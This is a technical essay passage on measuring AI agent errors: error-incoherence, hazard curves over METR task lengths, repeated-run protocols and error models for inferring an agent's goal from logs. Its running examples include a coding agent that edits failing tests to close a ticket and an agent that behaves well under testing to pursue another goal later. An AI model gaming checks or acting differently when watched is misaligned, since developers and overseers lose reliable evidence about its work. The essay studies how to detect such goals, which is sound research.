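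In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the paper's abstract emphasised the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. For example, Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. One of the paper's authors replied that two of its three main comparisons showed a clear rise, but those two are the survey and the small networks. The researchers' revised blog post fairly describes the relationship as inconsistent.

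### Whether variance shows that an agent has no goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to pursuing a stable goal. This is the paper's most important claim for someone inferring an agent's goal, and the one critics dispute most.

RobertM points out that error-incoherence is only a ratio, the share of error due to variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever misses its target. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent. The author who replied accepted the second example but argued that the first model would still be reassuring, because any unintended goal would differ from run to run. The researchers also agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing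 word, and they now use "error-incoherence" to make clear that they mean only this ratio.

Another commenter noted that random behaviour is sometimes the best way to pursue a goal. In rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player will lose to an observant opponent. An agent that selects invoices for a fraud check should choose some at random. If a benchmark expected one particular choice, these agents would have high variance even though they were pursuing their goals well.

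On a task with a clear target, an agent can vary its methods without increasing its error-incoherence, as long as the outcome is right. But the measure depends on whose target we use. Suppose the coding agent's only goal is to close the ticket, so it submits the first patch it generates, and half of these patches pass the tests. Its error-incoherence is 0.5 when measured against the tests, but it makes no errors if the target is closing the ticket. An agent can therefore show high variance on the developer's target while pursuing a completely stable goal that the developer didn't intend.

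A commenter who defended the paper reasonably argued that variance still provides some evidence. In this view, a highly capable agent with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it and would do the same thing each time, unless random choice was at least as good. Frequent random failures would therefore be evidence that an agent is not of this kind. But the argument assumes that the goal and the measured outcome are closely connected, which they are not in the ticket example. RobertM also worries that an agent could behave well during tests in order to pursue another goal later, and that its few test errors could all be random. One of the researchers replied that such an agent would count as biased because it would consistently achieve an unwanted outcome, but this is true only if somebody measures that outcome.

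The researchers say that their method needs a well-defined target and that this limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals. Error-incoherence is useful for deciding whether to rerun an agent. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the probabilities from several samples reduced the variance in proportion to the number of samples and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is harder for an agent whose actions can't be undone, and it would not correct a recurring error.

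### Half-lives for agents

Repeated runs can also help show whether errors accumulate during a task. Researchers first tried to work this out from how success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate at different lengths and reports the 50% time horizon, the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

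Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard per minute of human time. If its 50% horizon is h, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the p^t baseline with human minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

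For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322 given the noise. By eye, his curves fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, which had one more parameter. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He called the evidence only suggestive and asked for a formal comparison of the curves.

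Later analyses used the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale and κ sets the shape, which makes a large practical difference to anyone who needs a reliable agent. The hazard is constant if κ is 1. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Zhao reports that Hamilton (2026) found a shape of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In February 2026, Ord revised his view and concluded that agents' hazards systematically decline over the course of a task.

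| Shape κ | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 0.9 | 60 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 0.6 | 60 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 0.37 | 60 minutes | 3 minutes |

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that the hazard falls within any task, because a mix of hard and easy tasks can produce one even when the hazard in each task is constant. For example, the curve would fall if half the tasks at every length were hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half were easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes.

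| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Constant hazard that matches the average at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 40 minutes | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 160 minutes | under 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 0.6% |

The average falls much more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group. Someone who saw only the averages might think the agent becomes more reliable after the first few minutes.

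Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Zhao shows how general it is. METR's fitted curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β controls how steeply success falls. Whenever β is 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve. β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was almost exactly a quarter.

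The hazard within each task could even be rising. Zhao assumes that an agent's success probability on a task is

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

Z is the difficulty of the task, which varies between tasks. Here k is the shape of the hazard within a task, not the number of runs in pass^k. The hazard rises during the task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Under this model, a success curve with a given β can come from any k that is at least as large as β. For example, a curve with β = 0.8 is compatible with a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2). Collecting more tasks with one run each would make the curve more precise but would not help to choose between these values of k.

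### Estimating the hazard from pairs of runs

Pairs of runs can distinguish these cases, because both runs face the same difficulty Z. The argument takes four steps.

1. One run of a task succeeds with probability exp(−Z (t/s)^k).
2. Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z (t/s)^k).
3. Since 2 is (2^(1/k))^k, we can move it inside the bracket, which gives exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t/s)^k). This is the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long.
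4. Averaging over all levels of difficulty gives the rule for the whole set of tasks:

pass^2 at length t = single-run success at length 2^(1/k) × t

So the analyst measures pass^2 on tasks of one length, then finds the length at which single runs succeed at that same rate. The matching lengths for 30-minute tasks are as follows.

| k | Hazard within a task | 2^(1/k) | Matching length for single runs |
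|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falling | 4 | 120 minutes |
| 1 | Constant | 2 | 60 minutes |
| 2 | Rising | 1.41 | 42 minutes |
| Infinite | No failures up to some length, then certain failure | 1 | 30 minutes |

The same argument works for any number of runs, with that number in place of 2. Merlet Echavarría (2026), cited by Zhao, analyzed METR's data and found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. The observed ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises.

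### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the two-run formula to both public releases of METR's data, TH1.0 (170 tasks) and TH1.1 (228 tasks), which have 155 tasks in common. Runs that METR started together might share conditions, so the most careful estimates use only pairs of runs from different batches, separated by gaps of at least an hour. The table gives these estimates for every model with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes and enough such pairs. A value of 1/k below 1 means a rising hazard under Zhao's assumptions.

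| Release | Model | 1/k | 95% interval | 2^(1/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | o4-mini | 0.375 | 0.198–0.762 | 1.30 |
| TH1.0 | o3 | 0.388 | 0.172–0.763 | 1.31 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5 | 0.304 | 0.124–0.535 | 1.23 |
| TH1.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.162–0.788 | 1.35 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.243 | 0.030–0.608 | 1.18 |
| TH1.1 | Claude 4 Opus | 0.673 | 0.368–1.189 | 1.59 |
| TH1.1 | o3 | 0.462 | 0.214–0.880 | 1.38 |
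| TH1.1 | GPT-5 | 0.446 | 0.226–0.818 | 1.36 |
| TH1.1 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.517 | 0.272–0.966 | 1.43 |
| TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.570 | 0.275–1.052 | 1.48 |

For GPT-5 in TH1.0, two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks about as often as one run succeeds on 74-minute tasks. With a constant hazard, the single-run task length would be 120 minutes. All five intervals in TH1.0 lie below 1, as do three of the five in TH1.1. An interval entirely above 1 would have been evidence for a falling hazard, but Zhao's main analyses found none for any model.

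The TH1.1 result is less secure because it depends on how METR obtained the human times. METR timed people on some tasks and estimated the time for others. When Zhao used only the timed tasks, none of the ten leading models had an interval below 1. In TH1.0, three out of five models still had an interval below 1 under the same restriction, but that analysis included pairs from the same batch.

### The assumptions behind the estimates

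These results depend on assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify:

- Runs of a task are independent once we know how difficult the task is. If runs share other conditions, they agree more often, and the hazard seems to rise when it doesn't. Using separate batches removes conditions shared within a batch, but not a fault that lasts through all of them.
- The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
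- Neither the number of reruns nor the exclusion of faulty runs depends on the results in a way that distorts the comparison. In one of Zhao's examples, where harder and longer tasks are more likely to enter the analysis, a true 1/k of 1 comes out as 1.14.
- Changes in the kinds of task from one length to another do not distort the formula.
- The success curve has the shape that METR fits to it.
- A task that takes a person two hours behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

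Errors in the human times matter too, though ordinary random errors would make 1/k too high and so hide a rising hazard. Zhao also tested whether runs in the same batch agreed more than runs in different batches and found no sign that they did. But the test detected an extra correlation of 0.1 in only 5–13% of simulations.

The last assumption in the list matters most for judging whether errors accumulate. METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Suppose an agent always solves tasks that need only skills it has, never solves the others, and longer tasks more often need a missing skill. Pass^2 would equal the single-run rate, so 1/k would be 0. In Zhao's model, this would appear as a hazard that jumps from zero to certain failure, but no error in this example leads to another. Since 83% of sets were unanimous, something like this might partly explain the low values of 1/k.

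Self-conditioning would also produce a rising hazard. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit both explanations and that only tasks observed at several lengths can separate them. The firmest conclusion is therefore that neither the decline of success with task length nor the repeated runs show that agents become less likely to fail as they go along.

### A protocol for repeated runs

An analyst who can rerun the coding agent can separate the three kinds of error more directly.

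1. Fix the model version, T, the scaffold and the prompt. To study several prompts, run each one several times, so that variation between prompts can be separated from variation between runs.
2. Run each task at least five times, in at least two batches on different days. For pass^2 over a large set of tasks, two runs each are enough. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Conclusions about a single task need more runs. If the agent fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% after five runs, 26% after ten and 10% after thirty (at 95% confidence).
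3. Save the patch and the list of failed tests from every run. Without them, there is no way to tell whether an agent that always fails is making the same mistake.
4. Calculate the single-run success rate and pass^2, using pairs from different batches. From these, calculate the chance that a fresh run would fix a failure, (single-run rate − pass^2) / (1 − single-run rate). Then calculate pass^2 again from pairs in the same batch.
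5. Keep the tasks that every run solved or no run solved. Removing them makes agents look less consistent than they are. Zhao shows that even dropping tasks because all or none of the other models solved them can distort the estimate of the hazard.
6. To test for accumulating errors, build the same kind of task at several lengths. The agent could repair one, two, four or eight similar functions in a single run, each with its own test. Shuffle the order in each run, so that the harder functions don't always come last.

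If the agent repairs each function with probability 0.9 and errors are independent, it should repair every function in 90%, 81%, 66% and 43% of runs with one, two, four and eight functions, respectively. Testing each function separately also shows how the failure rate changes with a function's position in the run.

| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass^2 is close to the square of the single-run rate | The tasks are about equally difficult, and failures vary from run to run |
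| Pass^2 is close to the single-run rate, and failed runs contain the same wrong patch | A recurring error, such as a missing skill, a false belief or an unintended goal |
| Pass^2 is close to the single-run rate, but failed runs contain different wrong patches | The agent can't do some of the tasks, and its failed attempts are partly random |
| Pairs from the same batch agree more than pairs from different batches | The runs share conditions such as a faulty server, so pass^2 from the same batch is too high |
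| The failure rate is the same at every position | Errors don't accumulate over these lengths |
| The failure rate rises with position | Errors accumulate, or the agent gets worse as its context grows |
| The failure rate falls with position | The agent learns from the earlier repairs |

Repeating the same task won't show whether a recurring error comes from a missing skill or an unintended goal. The analyst has to change the task, for instance by telling the agent which line is wrong. If the agent then repairs the bug, it probably lacked the skill to find it, but if it still submits the old patch, it may not be trying to repair the bug. If errors become more frequent later in a run, a planted-error test like the one for self-conditioning can show whether earlier errors or the longer context caused the increase.

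## Choosing an error model when inferring an agent's goal

Suppose the coding agent is trying to repair the invoice bug but wrongly decides that the failing test is out of date. It spends ten steps changing the expected total, adjusting related tests and updating the documentation. An agent that only wanted to close the ticket might have done the same. To infer the goal from a log of these steps, an analyst needs to know how probable the log is under each goal. That depends on an error model, which is an assumption about how an agent with a given goal goes wrong.

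### What the wrong error model costs

Suppose an agent that wants to close the ticket would take each of the ten steps with probability 0.8. An agent that wants to repair the bug would take each step with probability 0.2, because it would do better to return to the code. Each step then favours the closing goal by 4 to 1. If errors are independent, the ten ratios multiply to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

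But perhaps the agent chooses a plan once and then follows it, whatever its goal. In that case

P(log | goal) = Σ P(plan | goal) × P(log | plan)

where the sum runs over all plans. Only the plan to change the test could have produced this log, and P(log | plan) is the same for both goals, so it cancels. If a repairing agent chooses this plan 10% of the time and a closing agent chooses it 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1.

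The choice of error model can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the analyst was 99% sure beforehand that the agent wanted to repair the bug. A likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 against that goal lowers this to 92%, while a ratio of a million to one lowers it to about 0.01%.

Later steps provide some evidence if the agent has a chance to notice its mistake. Suppose a repairing agent has a 10% chance of abandoning the plan at each of the nine steps after the first, and a closing agent never abandons it. If the agent continues through all nine steps, the odds that it is a closing agent rise from 9:1 to about 23:1.

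### Step-level Boltzmann with a fitted β

The step-level model multiplies one softmax per action:

P(log | goal) = Πₜ exp(β Q(sₜ,aₜ)) / Σ exp(β Q(sₜ,a′))

Q holds the values for that goal. The analyst can fit β on runs where the goal is known by choosing the β that makes the agent's actions most probable. This model takes little compute when a planner can supply the values. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, for example, gets them from the length of the shortest plan to each goal. The model also suits errors that are isolated slips, such as a mistyped file name.

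A model with a fitted β can still badly underestimate the probability of repeated errors. Suppose a repairing agent follows a wrong plan for all ten steps in 10% of runs and makes no errors in the rest. If the right action is always one unit better than a single alternative, the fitted β is ln 9, or about 2.2, which reproduces the overall error rate of 10%. But the model gives ten errors in a row a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, when the true probability is 0.1.

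*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the state. This would help if the coding agent made most of its errors in large, complicated files. But errors at successive steps are still independent given the state, so the model can't represent a false belief that the agent carries from one step to the next.

### Boltzmann choice among whole plans

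The path-level model applies a single softmax to complete trajectories:

P(trajectory | goal) ∝ exp(β × total reward of the trajectory)

The path-level model avoids the problem in the three-plan example, where the step-level rule gave too much probability to the plan whose first step no other plan shared, but it doesn't make errors persist. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) show in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that it gives the same probabilities as an agent that chooses its actions at random, with fixed probabilities for each state. Once we know the current state, the agent's earlier actions don't help us predict its next one.

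In one example, a person can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the reward is known, the path-level model still predicts route B with high probability on the fifth day.

In the ten-step example, the path-level model adds up the reward lost at every step, so the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with its length. Getting the 9-to-1 answer requires separate rules for choosing a plan and carrying it out. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses such a model to infer, from one to three demonstrations, what a person wanted a robot to learn. The model has one Boltzmann rule for choosing a plan and another for executing it, so a person can choose a poor plan and carry it out well.

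The system's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of vision-language planners after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. The planners did no inference of this kind, so the comparison doesn't show how much separating choice from execution contributed.

An analyst who uses this model has to list the agent's possible plans. If the true plan isn't on the list, the log will be very improbable under every goal. If splitting one plan into two variants changes the inferred goal, the analyst's choice of list is determining the answer.

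### Planners with limited search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, place the errors in the planning instead of the acting. Their model agent works as follows:

1. It draws a random search budget, the maximum number of states it will examine.
2. It searches forward from its current state and picks each state to examine with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). Here f is the cost of reaching that state plus the estimated distance from there to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is.
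3. When the search stops, it adopts the partial plan that leads to the last state it picked.
4. It follows this plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, and then plans again.

The model still contains a softmax, but it applies to the states the agent considers while searching, and a single bad search can produce many bad actions. In one example, an agent uses its only key on the nearest door and can then no longer reach the gem it wants. In the model, this mistake comes from a search that stopped too early.

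The researchers' program keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends them as new actions arrive and drops those that fit badly. In a pilot study, eight people judged an agent's likely goal at several points in ten logs. The program's probabilities correlated with their judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a step-level Boltzmann model. In one log, the agent turned back to fetch a second key. The Boltzmann model kept favouring the wrong gem because, under random action noise, an agent is fairly likely to undo its own moves.

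The results for accuracy are less one-sided. The table shows each model's performance three quarters of the way through the logs.

| Task | Possible goals | Probability given to true goal: limited search | Probability given to true goal: Boltzmann | True goal ranked first: limited search | True goal ranked first: Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 67% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 74% | 80% |
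| Block words | 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 91% | 96% |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 87% | 100% |

The limited-search model gave the true goal a higher probability in three of the four tasks, but the Boltzmann model ranked the true goal first more often in all four. The comparison was unfair to both models. This version of the Boltzmann model was given the logs in advance, which helped it compute accurate values, and without that help it did much worse on the three larger tasks. But its noise parameter was fixed at 1 instead of fitted, and the limited-search model had generated the logs that contained mistakes.

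Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the program on logs from other kinds of agent. With logs from five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the doors, keys and gems task and 73% of the time in the block words task. With logs from Boltzmann agents, the figures were 58% and 82%. The program therefore remains useful when its model of the agent is wrong, though these tasks have only three and five possible goals, respectively.

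Later work combines bad planning with random slips. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the agent uses a limited search to estimate the value of each action and then chooses one by a Boltzmann rule. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) adds the agent's beliefs, so a false belief can explain a series of actions, such as writing every page of a website in the wrong directory.

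The agent in Ying and colleagues' model always corrects its beliefs to match what it observes. But Wang and colleagues found that language-model agents in failed runs often ignored evidence against a mistaken belief. An analyst of such agents would need a model in which a belief can persist for a while despite contrary evidence. Ying and colleagues also scored their system on how closely it matched human judgments, which isn't the same as finding the true goal.

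For the coding agent, the main obstacle is practical. Searching over the states of a code repository requires a good estimate of how far each state is from the goal, and a language model may not plan by searching this way.

### Errors that persist across a run

Laidlaw and Dragan's own proposal, the Boltzmann policy distribution, makes the agent choose a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every action in every state:

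P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

In this model, the agent draws one policy and keeps it, so each action an observer sees is evidence about the policy and therefore about later actions. An observer who has seen the agent take route A for four days would predict route A again.

How quickly the prediction changes depends on a setting for how consistent policies tend to be before reward is taken into account. With the researchers' setting of 0.2, two available actions and no difference in reward, seeing an action once raises the predicted chance of a repeat in that state from 0.5 to 0.86, and seeing it four times raises it to 0.95.

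Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on many recordings of human play, although it adapted to each player within an episode of less than three minutes.

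The players' reward was known in these tests, and the researchers leave the inference of unknown rewards to future work. But they argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover the right reward from behaviour. This is a good reason to test any error model on runs with known goals before using it to infer unknown ones.

An analyst of a language-model agent has to decide how long each policy lasts. If every run contains the same wrong patch, one policy should cover all the runs. If a false belief appears in only some runs, the analyst should draw a new policy for each run. The policy model will fit badly if the agent repeats a mistake for ten steps and then stops making it in the same state, because the policy doesn't change within a run.

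### Switching between on track and off track

A switching model allows the agent to recover. It takes the earlier two-state model of derailment and recovery and gives each state its own rule for choosing actions. A repairing agent that is on track acts on its goal, while one that is off track follows the mistaken plan. Since the analyst can't see which state the agent is in, they find the probability of the log by summing over every possible sequence of states. A computer can do this quickly by updating a running total for each state at every step.

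For the ten-step log, suppose a repairing agent starts on track and goes off track with probability 0.02 per step. It takes each logged step with probability 0.2 when on track and 0.8 when off track. A closing agent takes each logged step with probability 0.8.

| Error model | Odds for the closing goal | P(closing) with even prior odds | P(closing) with a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1,048,576 to 1 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
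| Switching, recovery 0.18 per step | 190 to 1 | 0.995 | 0.66 |
| Switching, recovery 0.02 per step | 45 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| One choice of plan | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The slower an agent recovers from mistakes, the less a long mistake reveals about its goal.

A model with an off-track state can explain any behavior as a mistake. If the analyst fits the probabilities of entering and leaving that state to the same log, the model may treat a real wish to close the ticket as a long mistake. The analyst should therefore estimate these probabilities from other runs in which the goal is known. If the agent would have to stay off track for much longer than those runs suggest to produce the log, a mistake is an unlikely explanation.

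### Resampling the model under each goal

With access to the agent itself, an analyst can estimate the probability of a log without writing down a formula for errors:

1. Write one prompt for each candidate goal, and keep the task, tools, model version and T the same.
2. Run the agent many times with each prompt.
3. Sort the runs by a feature chosen in advance, such as whether the agent changed the test instead of the code.
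4. Use the share of runs with the logged feature as P(log | goal).

If 90 of 100 closing runs and 10 of 100 repairing runs change the test, the odds are 9 to 1, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 16. The feature has to be broad, because two runs almost never produce the same full trajectory. These frequencies include the effects of wording, forking tokens, self-conditioning and T, which every formula above approximates or leaves out.

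Giving an agent a goal in a prompt may not reproduce the effect of training it to have that goal. Suppose training has given the agent a habit of closing tickets that overrides its instructions. It will then change the test equally often with both prompts, so the odds will be 1 to 1 however strong the habit is. In this case, the method compares two instructions instead of the two products of training that the analyst wants to compare.

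A prompt can also exaggerate a goal. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked language models to be informative, kind or both. The instructions shifted the models' choices in the expected directions, but more strongly than they had shifted people's. If a prompted closing agent changes the test in 90% of runs but a trained one would do so in 60%, the odds should be 6 to 1, not 9 to 1.

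With an open-weight model, an analyst could instead train one copy towards each goal and resample from the copies. This comes closer to answering the question, but it takes much more compute, and the copies may still differ from the agent in the log.

### How sensitive an inferred goal is to a wrong error model

Several groups have studied misspecification, where the assumed error model differs from the process that produced the behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which wrong models would still give an acceptable reward function if the analyst had unlimited data. The inferred reward meets their weaker standard if it has the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

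"Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" concludes that the Boltzmann model tolerates more kinds of misspecification than the assumption of perfect choice, but that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions change the environment. A similar problem arises when an agent doesn't realize it is in the wrong directory, because it plans with false beliefs about what its commands will do while the analyst assumes it knows their true effects.

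Under the stricter standard, very little misspecification is safe. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes a model similar to the Boltzmann model that rewards the agent for acting randomly. The only safe error in this model is a wrong weight on randomness, and the result for Boltzmann agents is similar. A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred rewards. It is no longer harmless when the analyst has already fixed the values for two goals, as in the single test run considered at the start.

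In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large the error in the reward can be. Their distance between two rewards is 0 when both rank all policies the same way, and it can't exceed 1. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

This can happen when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose an agent edits 50.5% of the time and runs the tests 49.5% of the time. A Boltzmann analyst infers a slight preference for editing. If an unmodelled habit shifts one percentage point from editing to running the tests, the analyst infers the exact opposite reward. The distance between the two rewards is 1, because the measure ignores how strong a preference is.

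Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They agree that small biases, chosen to do the most harm, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the behaviour model. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, that a single reward fits best, fails in most real cases. They add that the distance Hong and Bhatia use can be small even between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders.

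The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that knowing the type of error matters more than how irrational the agent is. Some biases even made rewards easier to infer when the observer knew about them. But when the observer assumed a Boltzmann agent whatever the actual bias, the resulting loss was much larger than the differences between the biases. In one example, an agent that can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because it hasn't noticed a better one further away. An observer that assumes a Boltzmann agent concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

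Most of the theory allows any reward function. Choosing between two goals is easier, because a modest error in each probability usually doesn't change which goal comes out as more likely. This is much less reliable for long logs, where the errors can compound. An analyst who overstates the evidence from each step by a factor of 1.5 will overstate the total by a factor of 58 after ten steps.

### Fitting goal and error models to language models

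Researchers have begun to fit such models to language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared gpt-oss-20b, sampled at T = 0.7, with an optimal planner on grids the model had to cross. They estimated its action probabilities by counting actions over repeated runs, because the probability of the action token approaches 1 after the model has reasoned. Okcu and colleagues described the same language model with a Boltzmann model in the belief-action gap study.

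The agent took fewer optimal steps and made more varied choices in larger grids and in grids with more walls. A single β fitted across all the grids would not capture this. The pattern also shows why failure is poor evidence about goals, since the agent had the same instructions in every grid but found some grids harder.

The agent's errors were also systematic. In one set of grids, it had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In grids with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

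If the only reward is for reaching the exit, a Boltzmann model gives equal probability to mistakes that reduce the expected reward by the same amount, whether or not they lead to the key. An analyst who didn't know the instructions might infer that the agent wanted keys, when it may only have learned that keys in games usually matter. Telling the agent that the key opens nothing would help distinguish these explanations. The bias toward the key affected few moves, since 97.2% of the agent's actions in the grids without a door were optimal.

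*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) separates several kinds of error that a single β would mix together. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in a given round, and then says which one is biased. The researchers fitted the same model to people and to a wide range of language models. The fitted model has parameters for memory, choice noise, fixed preferences for certain buttons, and attempts to press unavailable ones.

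The memory rule is

new evidence total = (1 − m) × old total + evidence from this round

The paper writes β for m. If m is zero, the player weighs all evidence equally. If m is positive, the player forgets, and if it is negative, the player is stubborn and gives early evidence too much weight. With m = −0.2, evidence from five rounds ago counts about 2.5 times as much as new evidence.

The most successful language models had m close to zero and little noise in their final choice, and more reasoning usually moved a model in that direction. In one game, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort kept favouring button C after the evidence had shifted to button A. An analyst using the Boltzmann model would count each of these choices as a separate mistake, although they all came from how gpt-oss-20b had weighed the first few rounds. Simulations with the fitted parameters reproduced the main features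 of the behaviour, which suggests the distinctions are useful, at least in this small task.

Murthy and colleagues fitted goals as well as noise. Language models read about someone who had, for example, baked a cake that deserved one star, and then chose among eight comments such as "not amazing". The fitted model is a softmax over a weighted sum of three values: giving true information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about both. The researchers separately asked the language models which comments were literally true of which ratings. Part of each comment's value therefore came from a source other than the choices, which avoids the empty fit described earlier, where an analyst infers the values from the choices themselves.

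The average squared error on data held back from the fitting was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameter values drawn at random. Random parameters are a weak baseline, and the researchers didn't report a comparison with a different error model. Each answer was also a single choice, so the study can't show whether errors persist over a run.

### Whether β is only a summary of imperfection

A defender of the Boltzmann model might reply that nobody believes agents literally consult a table of values and then draw at random, and that β only summarises how imperfect an agent is.

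For a single decision between two actions, some positive β in the Boltzmann model reproduces the agent's probabilities exactly whenever the agent takes the better action more than half the time. A fitted β can also give good average predictions over many separate decisions, or rank the goals correctly when the evidence is strong and the errors are nearly independent.

The Boltzmann model fails when the analyst multiplies evidence over a run, because β summarises how often errors occur but not whether they occur together. Lowering β can't fix this in general. To get odds of 9 to 1 from the ten-step log, we would have to divide β by about 6.3, so that each step favoured the closing goal by only 1.25 to 1. If the agent then followed the same plan for ten more steps, the model would give odds of 81 to 1, although the agent had still made only one choice. The smaller β would also understate the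 evidence from steps where the agent made a new choice.

### Whether a larger state restores independence

Another defence is that a language model is Markov in its full context, meaning the next token depends only on the text so far and the random draw. If errors seem to affect each other, the analyst has left something out of the state and should add it.

The premise is correct, and it gives the right answer in the ten-step example. After the first step, the context contains the plan to change the test. If agents with either goal would follow it, each later step has a ratio of 1 to 1, and the total stays at 9 to 1.

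But the Markov property only limits what the action probabilities can depend on. The Boltzmann model also requires them to follow the actions' values. With self-conditioning, the agent may take the best action less often even though that action's value hasn't changed. The enlarged state accounts for this change, but a Boltzmann model with a constant β still gives the wrong probabilities.

The analyst also cannot estimate a separate β for each full context from a log, because no full context recurs. Enlarging the state works when a small addition captures the effect of the past, such as whether the agent believes the test is out of date. The analyst can then compare many steps that share this belief. If no small addition is enough, the analyst can resample the agent from its full context, which does not use the Boltzmann formula.

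### Checks on an inferred goal

Before applying an error model to a log with an unknown goal, the analyst should test it on runs where the goal is known. The analyst fits each model on some of these runs and compares the probabilities the models give to the actions in the rest. The analyst should hold out whole runs instead of single steps, because one false belief may affect several steps in a run. Always predicting the most common action is a useful baseline.

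The analyst can then hide the known goals and infer them. About 90% of the inferences made with 90% confidence should be right. If half the runs have each goal and the agents choose plans with the probabilities in the ten-step example, one in ten of the runs that change the test will come from a repairing agent. Under the independent-error model, the figure would be about one in a million. A few dozen runs would be enough to reveal this discrepancy.

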